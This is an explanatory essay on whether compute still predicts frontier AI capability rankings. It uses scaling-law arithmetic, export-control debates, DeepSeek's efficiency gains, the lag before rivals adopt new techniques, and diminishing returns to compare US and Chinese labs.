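# Efficiency gains at compute-constrained AI labs and whether compute still predicts frontier capability

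## What it means for compute to predict capability

Large AI models learn by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations over data, which takes computing power, or "compute." Since about 2020, developers have relied on a pattern called a scaling law, in which models trained with more compute do better across a wide range of tasks, other things equal. Companies spend billions on chips because of this pattern. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly for the same reason, and some laws single out powerful models by the amount of compute used to train them. These decisions all assume that compute predicts what a model can do.

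In January 2025 that assumption came into doubt. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company subject to the export controls, released R1, a model with results similar to those of o1, the reasoning model of the US developer OpenAI. R1 built on DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly cost about $6 million to train. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store and that US markets shook. The chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. The fall makes sense if cheaper training means that developers will need fewer chips, and the same reasoning can easily lead to the claim that compute no longer matters. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew a milder conclusion: engineers in China were learning to use limited computing resources more efficiently, and the controls might be speeding up the progress that Washington wanted to slow.

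A few weeks earlier, Hampton (2025) had looked at a similar case in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*. The founder of 01.AI, another Chinese company, put the training cost of its Yi-Lightning model at $3 million, against an estimated $80 to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Hampton argued that whether such efficiency defeats export controls depends on whether one cares about relative or absolute capabilities. The distinction matters well beyond export controls. Relative ranking is the claim that, among labs at one date, the one with more compute has the more capable model. Absolute mapping is the claim that a given amount of compute always produces models of a given capability. A cheap, strong model is clear evidence against absolute mapping. Its effect on relative ranking depends on what the other labs do next.

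### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates 4×10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4×10²⁵ FLOP for o1.

Total lab compute is all the computing a company can use for experiments, training and serving users. It is far larger than the training compute of any one model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on the final training runs of released models with their spending on all research and development compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai (also known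 as Zhipu AI) and MiniMax. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its video models. The rest of the spending went on things like trial runs, synthetic data and models that were never released. These figures exclude the compute used to serve users.

"The lab with more compute" can mean the lab that used more compute to train a model or the lab that has more compute in total. A lab with many chips can still train a modest model because it needs the chips for customers or experiments. Rules written in FLOP refer to training compute. Arguments about which lab will lead usually concern total compute, because labs use experiments to learn how to train the next model well.

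An efficiency multiplier is the factor by which a technique cuts the compute needed for the same result, so a 2x multiplier halves it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei uses "compute multiplier" for much the same thing. He says every leading AI company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and occasionally finds one of about 10x. Amodei measures gains in dollars, so he also counts improvements in chips. If compute is measured in FLOP, a better chip gives a lab more compute for its money but doesn't change the multiplier.

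Effective compute is training compute times the efficiency multiplier of the methods used. A lab that spends 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as some baseline has 4×10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. The baseline has to be stated because methods keep improving across the field. Hampton cites an estimate by researchers at MIT and Epoch AI that the compute needed to train a language model to a set level halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.5x to 2.8x a year. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain was about 4x a year, including hardware. Relative ranking therefore has to compare labs at the same date, because a new model that matches a year-old one with a third of the compute may only be keeping pace with the field.

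### A simple model

Amodei illustrates scaling with invented round numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, which makes the score a straight line in the logarithm of compute. With the efficiency multiplier included, the rule is

S = a + b·log₁₀(M·C)

where S is the capability score, C is compute, M is the efficiency multiplier, b is the number of points that a tenfold increase buys (20 in Amodei's illustration) and a fixes the zero of the scale. M and C enter only as a product, so a 10x technique is worth exactly as much as ten times the compute.

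Take two labs, A with more compute and B with less. Subtracting one score from the other removes a and leaves

S_A − S_B = b·log₁₀(C_A/C_B) − b·log₁₀(M_B/M_A)

If both labs use the same methods, M_B/M_A equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the gap depends only on the ratio of their compute, however large the shared multiplier is. Epoch AI likewise observes that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a trick.

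Under this formula, the smaller lab, B, overtakes A only if M_B/M_A is greater than C_A/C_B, meaning that its advantage in efficiency exceeds A's advantage in compute. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute has to be more than ten times as efficient as the rival is at that time.

Suppose b is 10 points, lab A trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and lab B with 10²⁵, and a is set so that A starts with a score of 60. B then finds a technique with a 4x multiplier, and A later adopts it.

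| Stage | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Compute needed for a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old methods | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Only B has the 4x technique | 60 | 56 | 4 | 10²⁶ FLOP at A, 2.5×10²⁵ at B |
| Both have it | 66 | 56 | 10 | 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP |

A leads throughout, and its lead is the same size at the end as at the start. But the initial estimate that a score of 60 takes 10²⁶ FLOP is now wrong by a factor of four. Compute therefore still predicts the ranking, even though the original mapping from compute to score has failed. In the middle stage, B gains six points on a rival with ten times its compute, which is easy to mistake for the ranking breaking down.

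The prediction could break down. With a 12x technique, B would lead by a little under a point until A caught up. The length of that lead depends on the adoption lag, which is the time between one lab's first use of a technique and a rival's use of it in a released model. If A can never adopt the technique, B stays ahead for as long as the compute ratio holds.

The formula is rough, and some of what it leaves out bears directly on the dispute. It treats capability as a single score S, but two labs could each be ahead at different tasks. Amodei concedes that the scaling curve is "a crude average that ignores a lot of details", and adds that this average hides how much better Anthropic's Claude was than DeepSeek's models at some tasks, including real-world coding. The formula also gives a technique the same M at every size of training run. Some gains are scale-dependent, meaning that the multiplier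 grows or shrinks with the size of the run, so M no longer cancels even when both labs share the technique. M and C are also not really independent, because labs use so much compute to search for better methods.

Taken at face value, Epoch AI's figures mean that R1 got similar results to o1 with a tenth of the training compute, which would require a tenfold advantage in M. At the rates of progress above, roughly 2x of that comes from timing, since the estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which came out about seven months before V3. Amodei gives another reason. R1 and o1 both owed their reasoning skill to reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. That stage was new, every company was still spending little on it, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. During that period,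 several companies could produce good reasoning models from a strong starting model, whatever the size of their fleets. He expected this to end quickly as spending on the new stage rose. If he was right about the cause, R1 is weaker evidence of a high M at DeepSeek than the tenfold figure suggests.

### How large the gap is

A compute-constrained lab has several times less total compute than the labs with the most, because of export controls or lack of money. The most important examples are the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Several of them compete near the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, so they are a test of the claim that compute predicts capability rankings.

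In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI's lead was wider still. The underlying figures cover different periods: $6.8 billion for Anthropic over the full year, drawn from press reports, $180 million for MiniMax over three quarters, and $192 million for Z.ai over six months. At a constant pace, the two Chinese companies would have spent about $620 million over the year, or an eleventh of Anthropic's total. Because each lab trains on its own budget, the rank condition should use the separate ratios, which are about 18 to 1 for Anthropic over Z.ai and 28 to 1 over MiniMax. These ratios are probably a little high, since the two companies' spending likely grew during the year. At 10 points per tenfold difference, they amount to gaps of 12 to 15 points.

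The gap does not seem to have narrowed since. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports research and development expenses of about $317 million, and its revenue and gross profit imply a cost of sales of a little over $100 million. Both sums include wages and other costs, so their total of about $420 million is a rough ceiling on Z.ai's compute bill for the half-year, excluding any chips it bought but has not yet written off. Anthropic's bill for the same six months was about $9 billion, more than twenty times that ceiling, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

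Spending is an imperfect proxy for chips because labs pay different prices for different hardware. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and adding up the fleet. It covers only US developers so far, but there are estimates for China as a whole. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, "roughly a third of China's total compute", which implies a total near 2 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. These figures fit an estimate mentioned in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The agreement is loose, though, because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

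The differences among the US labs are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these medians for December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The largest figure is less than three times the smallest, so a single 4x technique held by SpaceXAI alone would satisfy the rank condition against every other lab on the list. The figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are so close, and their uncertainty ranges overlap so much, that compute does not really predict which should lead. Compute predicts relative ranking much better when one lab has ten or twenty times as much as another.

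### How constrained DeepSeek was

Sources disagree about which side of that line DeepSeek was on in January 2025. The Brookings commentary attributes its efficiency to scarcity, but Amodei denied that there was much scarcity. He cited press reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had, and concluded that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than they were. He also pointed out that the $6 million figure covered only one training run, not the company's total spending.

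His conclusion helped his case for tighter export controls, because he needed to show that the existing ones had not failed. A factor of two or three also looks too low for the largest US lab. Epoch AI now puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 at about 386,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight times 50,000, and some of DeepSeek's chips were H20s, a Hopper model that is less efficient for training. The factor is more plausible for a company like xAI (now SpaceXAI). If the ratio was two or three to one, a single good technique that the others lacked would have been enough to catch up, so V3 would be a poor test of whether efficiency can overcome a large compute deficit. It would be a much better test if the ratio was eight to one.

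Amodei also expected the gap to "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters, and the little evidence since then supports this. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds the four-to-one rate fair for running models but puts it at eight or ten to one for training at the frontier. DeepSeek also has chips outside this allocation, since it still appears to keep Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs. But even a fleet ten times the size of the allocation, with each B-series chip counted as two or three H100s, would be less than a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. On that evidence, the V4 models DeepSeek released in 2026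 are a cleaner test of whether compute predicts relative ranking than the earlier DeepSeek models that started the argument.

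## The case that relative compute still ranks the frontier

People who think that compute still decides which lab leads can accept that DeepSeek's methods were good. They claim that a good method works for any lab that uses it, and that the lab with the most chips gets the best model out of it. An early version of this argument was about data. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked whether methods that learn from less data would help data-poor firms compete with data-rich ones. They separated two effects. The access effect lets more firms reach a given level of performance, because that level now takes less data. The performance effect raises what each firm gets from the data it already has. Both effects reach every firm, so greater efficiency doesn't change the firms' ranking as long as they all have the same algorithms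 and their datasets and other assets stay the same.

### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, carried this argument over to compute. They start from the money i that a developer invests in training. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

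p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error on a test set. Capability means what the model can do in the world, and this may change abruptly as performance improves.

Both functions improve over time, which shifts the curve from investment to performance left and up. The leftward shift, called the access effect, lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The upward shift, called the performance effect, lets a developer train a better model on the same budget.

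If more compute always gives better performance and two labs are on the same curve, the lab with more compute performs better. This holds for any such curve, including the logarithmic one used earlier. The size of the lead depends on how efficiency gains work. Tucker and colleagues model them both as multiplying everyone's data by a constant and as adding a constant amount to it. In compute terms, a multiplier leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, but a constant addition shrinks it. Suppose lab A has 10²⁶ FLOP, lab B has 10²⁵, and some advance is worth an extra 10²⁶ to each. A then has 2×10²⁶ and B has 1.1×10²⁶, so A is still ahead, but by less than a factor of two.

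Pilz and colleagues illustrate the result with three kinds of actor: a large compute investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a company building models on a limited budget, and a compute-limited actor such as an academic group. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the academic group. By the time the others reach X, the large investor has used the same improvements to move well past it.

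Suppose that X takes a $300 million training run today and that this cost falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose also that the large investor spends $100 million per model, the secondary actor $10 million and the academics $10,000. The large investor reaches X after one year, the secondary actor after about three and the academics after a little over nine. When the secondary actor reaches X, the large investor still has ten times as much effective compute. The three actors stay in the same order throughout, even though X no longer costs $300 million.

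The example assumes that each actor's investment stays constant, that all actors have equal access to improvements, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues know that these assumptions are unrealistic and relax them one by one. In practice, the largest investors have raised their investment the fastest, which widens their lead. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Letting actors use each other's models weakens the leader's advantage, because a smaller developer can pay to query a leading model, download one that its developer has released, or steal one. Unequal access to improvements could favour the leader or smaller developers, and much of the dispute depends on which.

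The performance effect weakens on tasks with a maximum score, since a leader already near the top has little left to gain. Pilz and colleagues also grant that a large budget doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are hard to engineer. The ranking they defend holds among labs competent enough to use their chips.

### What leaders do with the savings

A leader that adopts a new technique could use it to train an equally capable model with less compute instead of a better model, and then its lead would shrink. In the earlier example, lab A scores 60, lab B scores 50, and each gains 6 points from a 4x technique that both adopt. If A instead cut its compute to a quarter and stayed at 60, B would come within 4 points. If the same thing happened with a second 4x technique, B would be 2 points ahead.

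Amodei argues that an AI company whose costs have halved still spends its full budget, or more, because a more intelligent model is worth so much. In his account, only a company's financial resources limit how much it spends. He applied this to DeepSeek, predicting that its innovations would "soon be applied by both US and Chinese labs" to models costing billions of dollars, and that these would be better than the multi-billion-dollar models the labs had previously planned.

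Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about spending in an essay written soon after R1's release, but rejected a popular argument for it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI considers this a poor guide, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total consumption, and no general law covers other markets. The effect on spending depends on how readily buyers replace other things with AI when AI gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and a fall in price raises the share of income that goes to AI if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one.

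The essay's evidence is historical. The compute needed for a given level of performance in pre-training, the main first stage of training a language model, has fallen by roughly 3x a year, while spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold. This refutes the idea that greater efficiency must reduce spending, though it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase, since investors could have had other reasons. As a counterexample, Epoch AI notes that spending on computing infrastructure rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, even as computers became vastly cheaper, then fell back after the dot-com crash. AI spending could also fall if progress stalled at roughly the level of chatbots and everyone who wanted one had one.

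That had not happened by 2026. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year already exceeded its bill for all of 2025. Rising spending across the industry doesn't preserve any one lab's lead, though, because the ranking depends on how much compute each lab has relative to the others. It would stay the same if every lab halved its compute, but it could change during a boom if a smaller lab grew faster than the leader.

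The leader also needs the technique to work at its own scale. Epoch AI expects all of V3's main innovations to help even in training runs larger than any so far, which would give big labs a reason to scale up further. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs for text it has already processed. The others improve a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. In early 2025, nobody outside the largest labs could test whether these innovations would help in such large runs.

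### Copying and independent discovery

Leading labs could copy a rival's efficiency techniques. In Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, Pilz and Heim (2025) argue that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can go far beyond current capabilities when they apply the same efficiency gains to their huge clusters. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Lin and Heim make the same point but add that the US companies may already have made similar discoveries and kept them private.

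Amodei leans towards this second possibility. He expected US companies to match DeepSeek's costs soon, mainly through their own usual progress and only secondarily, if at all, by copying. At an improvement of 4x a year, a model as good as the leading US models of early to mid-2024 should have cost three to four times less by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about 2x in compute terms, an estimate he called generous to DeepSeek, so a saving of about 8x would be normal for the period. Pilz and Heim reach a similar conclusion. They assume the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, add improvements in hardware, and estimate that a final training run for a model at GPT-4's level should have cost about $3 million in early 2025, compared with the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported.

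If V3 was on trend, DeepSeek's rivals were approaching the same point, and the ranking could hold even if none of them copied its techniques. It doesn't matter for the adoption lag whether a rival copied a technique or discovered it independently. This makes the argument stronger, because copying is easiest when the constrained lab publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, and independent discovery would continue if it stopped publishing. But it also makes the argument hard to check, because a leading lab that says little about its methods could have invented a technique first, copied it or never used it, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

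Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from April 2026, gives a clearer way to judge a source of efficiency, by whether it helps compute-poor labs much more than compute-rich ones.

Smaller labs may have some advantage in invention, because scarcity pushes them towards risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, whereas a large lab may stick to proven recipes because a failed run costs it much more. But testing ideas also takes compute, which large labs have more of. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is some evidence that large labs are better at invention, but it covers only famous breakthroughs, and a lab could be behind on those and still be ahead on training efficiency.

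Small and large labs copy each other. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and without knowing many of its details. Epoch AI estimates that the team's system, RoseTTAFold, used about half the compute and scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. Large labs, in turn, read the academic literature, hire researchers from smaller organisations, and can learn a great deal from a rival's open models. Even a lab that understood a new technique instantly would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

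Only distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs, clearly passes the test in the smaller labs' favour. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it. Overall, Epoch AI thinks efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute, but it acknowledges that the evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough large enough to change that conclusion.

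### How slow adoption would have to be

All of this assumes that leaders get new techniques reasonably soon. The sources so far don't quantify how soon, but the formula for effective compute allows a rough calculation. The calculation is an illustration based on assumed inputs, not a published estimate.

Take the case most favourable to the constrained lab, B. Suppose that all progress in efficiency comes from B, at a factor of g per year, and that A adopts each technique L years later. B is then always gᴸ times as efficient as A. If A has R times as much compute, the two labs draw level when gᴸ = R, which gives a break-even lag of

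L = log R / log g

If efficiency improves 4x a year and A trails B by six months, B's efficiency advantage stays at 4^0.5, or 2x. With ten times as much compute as B, A still has five times as much effective compute. To cancel the compute gap, the lag would have to be log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months.

The answer changes with the rate of progress and the size of the gap:

| Efficiency gain per year | Break-even lag at 3 to 1 | At 10 to 1 | At 20 to 1 |
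|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | 25 months | 53 months | 69 months |
| 3x | 12 months | 25 months | 33 months |
| 4x | 10 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 10x | 6 months | 12 months | 16 months |

The lowest rate is an estimate of algorithmic progress that Amodei's team published in 2020. The 3x figure is Epoch AI's estimate for pre-training, and 4x is Amodei's guess in early 2025, which includes hardware. The 10x row is hypothetical, in case progress has become much faster. When progress is faster, the leader loses more of its advantage with each month of delay. But even at 10x a year, a lab with ten times the compute could adopt every technique almost a year late and stay ahead.

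Efficiency gains can offset a smaller compute gap much more easily. Amodei put DeepSeek's compute disadvantage in early 2025 at a factor of two or three. If efficiency improves 4x a year, and in the extreme case where DeepSeek was the source of all progress, rivals would have to lag six to ten months in adopting its gains to cancel that disadvantage. Later estimates imply a ratio of eight to one between OpenAI's fleet and DeepSeek's, which would require a lag of 18 months.

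As the three-actor example shows, the break-even lag is also how long B would trail A in reaching any given capability if they shared every technique immediately. B would have to wait for progress to make up for its smaller compute. If progress is 3x a year and A has ten times B's compute, the wait is 25 months, as in the table. To overtake A, B therefore has to keep its methods from A for longer than this lag.

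In reality, A makes discoveries too. If each lab produced half of all progress and adopted the other's techniques after the same delay, their efficiency advantages would cancel out, however long the delay. But suppose A picked up B's published methods after six months, while B needed a year to work out A's secret ones. With efficiency improving 4x a year, A would end up about 1.4 times as efficient as B, and its lead would be larger than its compute alone would give it.

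These are averages, but techniques arrive in jumps, so one very large multiplier could still put B ahead for a few months. The calculation also leaves out techniques that A can never use, and enough of those would eventually outweigh any fixed compute gap.

### Unequal access

Equal access to efficiency gains is the least realistic part of the argument, but the inequalities that Pilz and colleagues describe favor the leaders. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. When leading labs stop publishing, their advances spread only through leaks, parallel invention and employees who change jobs. Some leading companies and their partners also design their own chips, which are probably cheaper for their own teams to use. Export controls widen the gap too, because Pilz and colleagues count cheaper hardware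 as an efficiency gain, and a Chinese lab that can't legally buy the newest chips doesn't get the full benefit of that gain.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises the same problem for the argument that models with small budgets eventually catch up with the frontier. It treats hardware and algorithmic progress as benefiting all developers, but concedes that a frontier company's innovations may not spread, because they are secret, rely on proprietary data, or suit only its own combination of models, hardware and software. Small developers would then catch up more slowly. A constrained lab's innovations could also fail to spread if they depended on hardware or a way of working that its rivals didn't share.

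### Interests behind the argument

Amodei has a stake in the outcome because he runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and his essay argues for tighter chip controls, a policy that makes little sense if compute doesn't matter. He says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train but gives no exact figure, so readers can't check how far V3 undercut it, and the 2x quality difference is his own judgement. His claim that V3 was merely on trend therefore deserves some caution. The argument about shared techniques doesn't depend on this private information. It assumes only that more compute helps and that leaders get the techniques in time, and his forecast that US labs would soon use them can be checked against later models.

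The support from other writers is not fully independent, because Heim is an author of the 2023 paper and of both the Just Security and RAND commentaries, which also call for stronger export controls. But the paper came out more than a year before R1, so he and his co-authors can't have devised the theory to explain away DeepSeek.

In the RAND commentary, Lin and Heim also respond to Brookings' suggestion, made in the same weeks, that the controls may be backfiring. They argue that scarcity also limits experiments, and that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. The second point is weak, because start-ups usually lack staff and money as well. Even if Brookings is right that scarcity leads to new techniques, the ranking would still hold as long as richer labs adopted them soon enough.

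According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek ranks V4-Pro first among open-weight models but behind two US models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the order that relative compute predicts, and DeepSeek's ranking is somewhat credible because the company has little reason to play down its own models.

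## The case that efficiency gains break the ranking as well

One release in the expected order doesn't settle whether compute will continue to predict how labs rank. Skeptics argue that constrained labs invent more because they have to. They also argue that extra compute adds less and less capability, so a large lead in compute eventually becomes a small lead in capability. Finally, they can point to gains that only followers can use, especially distillation, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI thinks that copying and distillation mainly help a lab catch up, and that only faster invention could put it in front.

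### Scarcity as a spur to invention

A lab without enough chips to improve its next model by training a bigger one has to find a better method. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* describes this incentive as applying to most start-ups, academia and, because of export controls, most Chinese AI companies.

In *DeepSeek*, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated a summary of a closed meeting in January 2025 where Chinese AI researchers and investors made a similar point. The participants said that small companies with few GPUs must put efficiency first, while large companies want a finished model as quickly as possible. A method that saves compute on 2,000 GPUs may also fail on 10,000, where keeping the run stable matters more. The participants put DeepSeek's fleet at 10,000 older A100 chips and possibly 3,000 H800s, and rejected the figure of 50,000. Their count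 comes to about 6,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a sixtieth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024. If they were right, efficiency made up for a much larger shortage of compute in V3 than Amodei suggested.

DeepSeek's own people gave explanations other than scarcity. In two interviews that Schneider and colleagues summarise, Liang stressed openness and innovation without immediate profit, and in the second he said he wanted to prove to other Chinese engineers that a domestic team could deliver "hardcore innovation". A DeepSeek employee told a Chinese newspaper that the company's success demonstrated "the power of young people". Scarcity could still have been a cause, but ambition and young staff would help a lab with more chips too. The participants at the meeting also thought DeepSeek might do better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips. Scarcity may therefore have steered DeepSeek's research towards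 efficiency without making it more productive overall.

A training run's larger size does not by itself give a lab more reason to avoid risky designs. Suppose a new design halves the cost of a run but has a 20% chance of failing, in which case the lab has to start again with the old design. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 70% of the old cost, whether the run costs $6 million or $1 billion. A failure costs the large lab more, but a success saves it proportionally more. The large lab has a reason to be more cautious only if something else differs, for example if a failed run would set it back months in a close race. A small lab may be unable to afford the old design, so the risky one is its only way to train a competitive model.

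### What invention costs

If inventing efficient methods took enormous amounts of compute, constrained labs would fall behind at it however motivated they were. Barnett (2025) tried to measure that compute in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

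Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, in most cases because they were faster ways of doing identical calculations and could be checked without a full training run. Barnett found that capping compute at the amount used for GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

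This is good evidence that a group can invent something useful without a frontier lab's compute. Seven of the 36 innovations came from academics, including FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a central operation in Transformers. Its experiments took about 6×10²⁰ FLOP. But the catalogue doesn't show whether scarcity makes researchers more inventive. Barnett says that his data come from a period when leading labs had plenty of compute, and that he doesn't model how researchers would adapt to a shortage. He finds it plausible that they would turn to ideas that take less compute to develop.

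Barnett's full table includes five of DeepSeek's own innovations, and three of them are among the five entries that took the most compute. These are its mixture-of-experts design (1.2×10²³ FLOP), multi-head latent attention (1.6×10²³) and its version of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several pieces of text ahead (1.7×10²³). A cap of 10²² FLOP would have allowed 24 of the 36 innovations but only one of DeepSeek's five. Together the five took about 5×10²³ FLOP, or 13% of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. DeepSeek might have managed with less, since Barnett counts the compute researchers used and they may not have needed all of it. Even so, its best-known ideas don't look like the work of a lab that barely had enough compute for experiments.

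These figures also understate the compute needed to invent a method, because papers usually leave out failed experiments, and many don't test whether the method still works at large scale. This supports Epoch AI's reply to the scarcity argument, that labs with more compute can test more ideas and probably invent faster. The reply is compatible with Barnett's result, since a lab may be able to find an idea with a small experiment but need a much larger one to trust it in a large run.

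The compute needed to develop innovations is also rising. Among innovations that needed a substantial amount, Barnett finds that the amount grew about 2.5x a year. If that continues, the median requirements in 2028 will be 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek could run experiments of that size, but fewer of them than a rival with ten times its compute.

Even if a compute-constrained lab invented new methods faster than its richer rivals, it would still have to keep those methods from them for longer than the break-even lag. If efficiency improves 4x a year, that lag is about 20 months against a rival with ten times the compute.

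### Diminishing returns

The argument from diminishing returns doesn't require the constrained lab to be especially inventive. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base their version on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in a sample. Lower is better. They use a published scaling law:

L(C) = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the other term by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.7, which removes about 30% of what is left. As that term shrinks, each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that this is easy to miss in the graphs from OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, because both axes are logarithmic and the curve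 looks like a steady decline.

Suppose lab A always has ten times the effective compute of lab B. The formula then gives:

| Effective compute of B | Effective compute of A | Loss of B | Loss of A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 2.116 | 1.991 | 0.125 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.904 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.800 | 1.770 | 0.030 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.749 | 1.734 | 0.015 |

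A keeps its tenfold lead in compute throughout, but the difference in loss halves with each hundredfold increase.

Gundlach and colleagues consider a case that looks much worse for the smaller developer. It spends $1,000 on training a model every year, while a leader starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6x a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4x a year and algorithms that improve 2.8x. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9x a year for the small developer and 14x for the leader, and the difference in loss after t years is

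ΔL = 1070·(3.9ᵗ·C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070·(14ᵗ·C₀)^(−0.155)

where C₀, the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, is about 10²⁰ FLOP. At first the leader pulls away because its compute grows faster. Once its loss is close to the floor, it has little left to gain, while the small developer still has plenty. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 by year ten. By then the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much compute as the small developer.

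The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent is 0.057, an older estimate from OpenAI's 2020 work, the peak comes after about ten years. All of this also assumes the formula holds for training runs far larger than those used to fit it.

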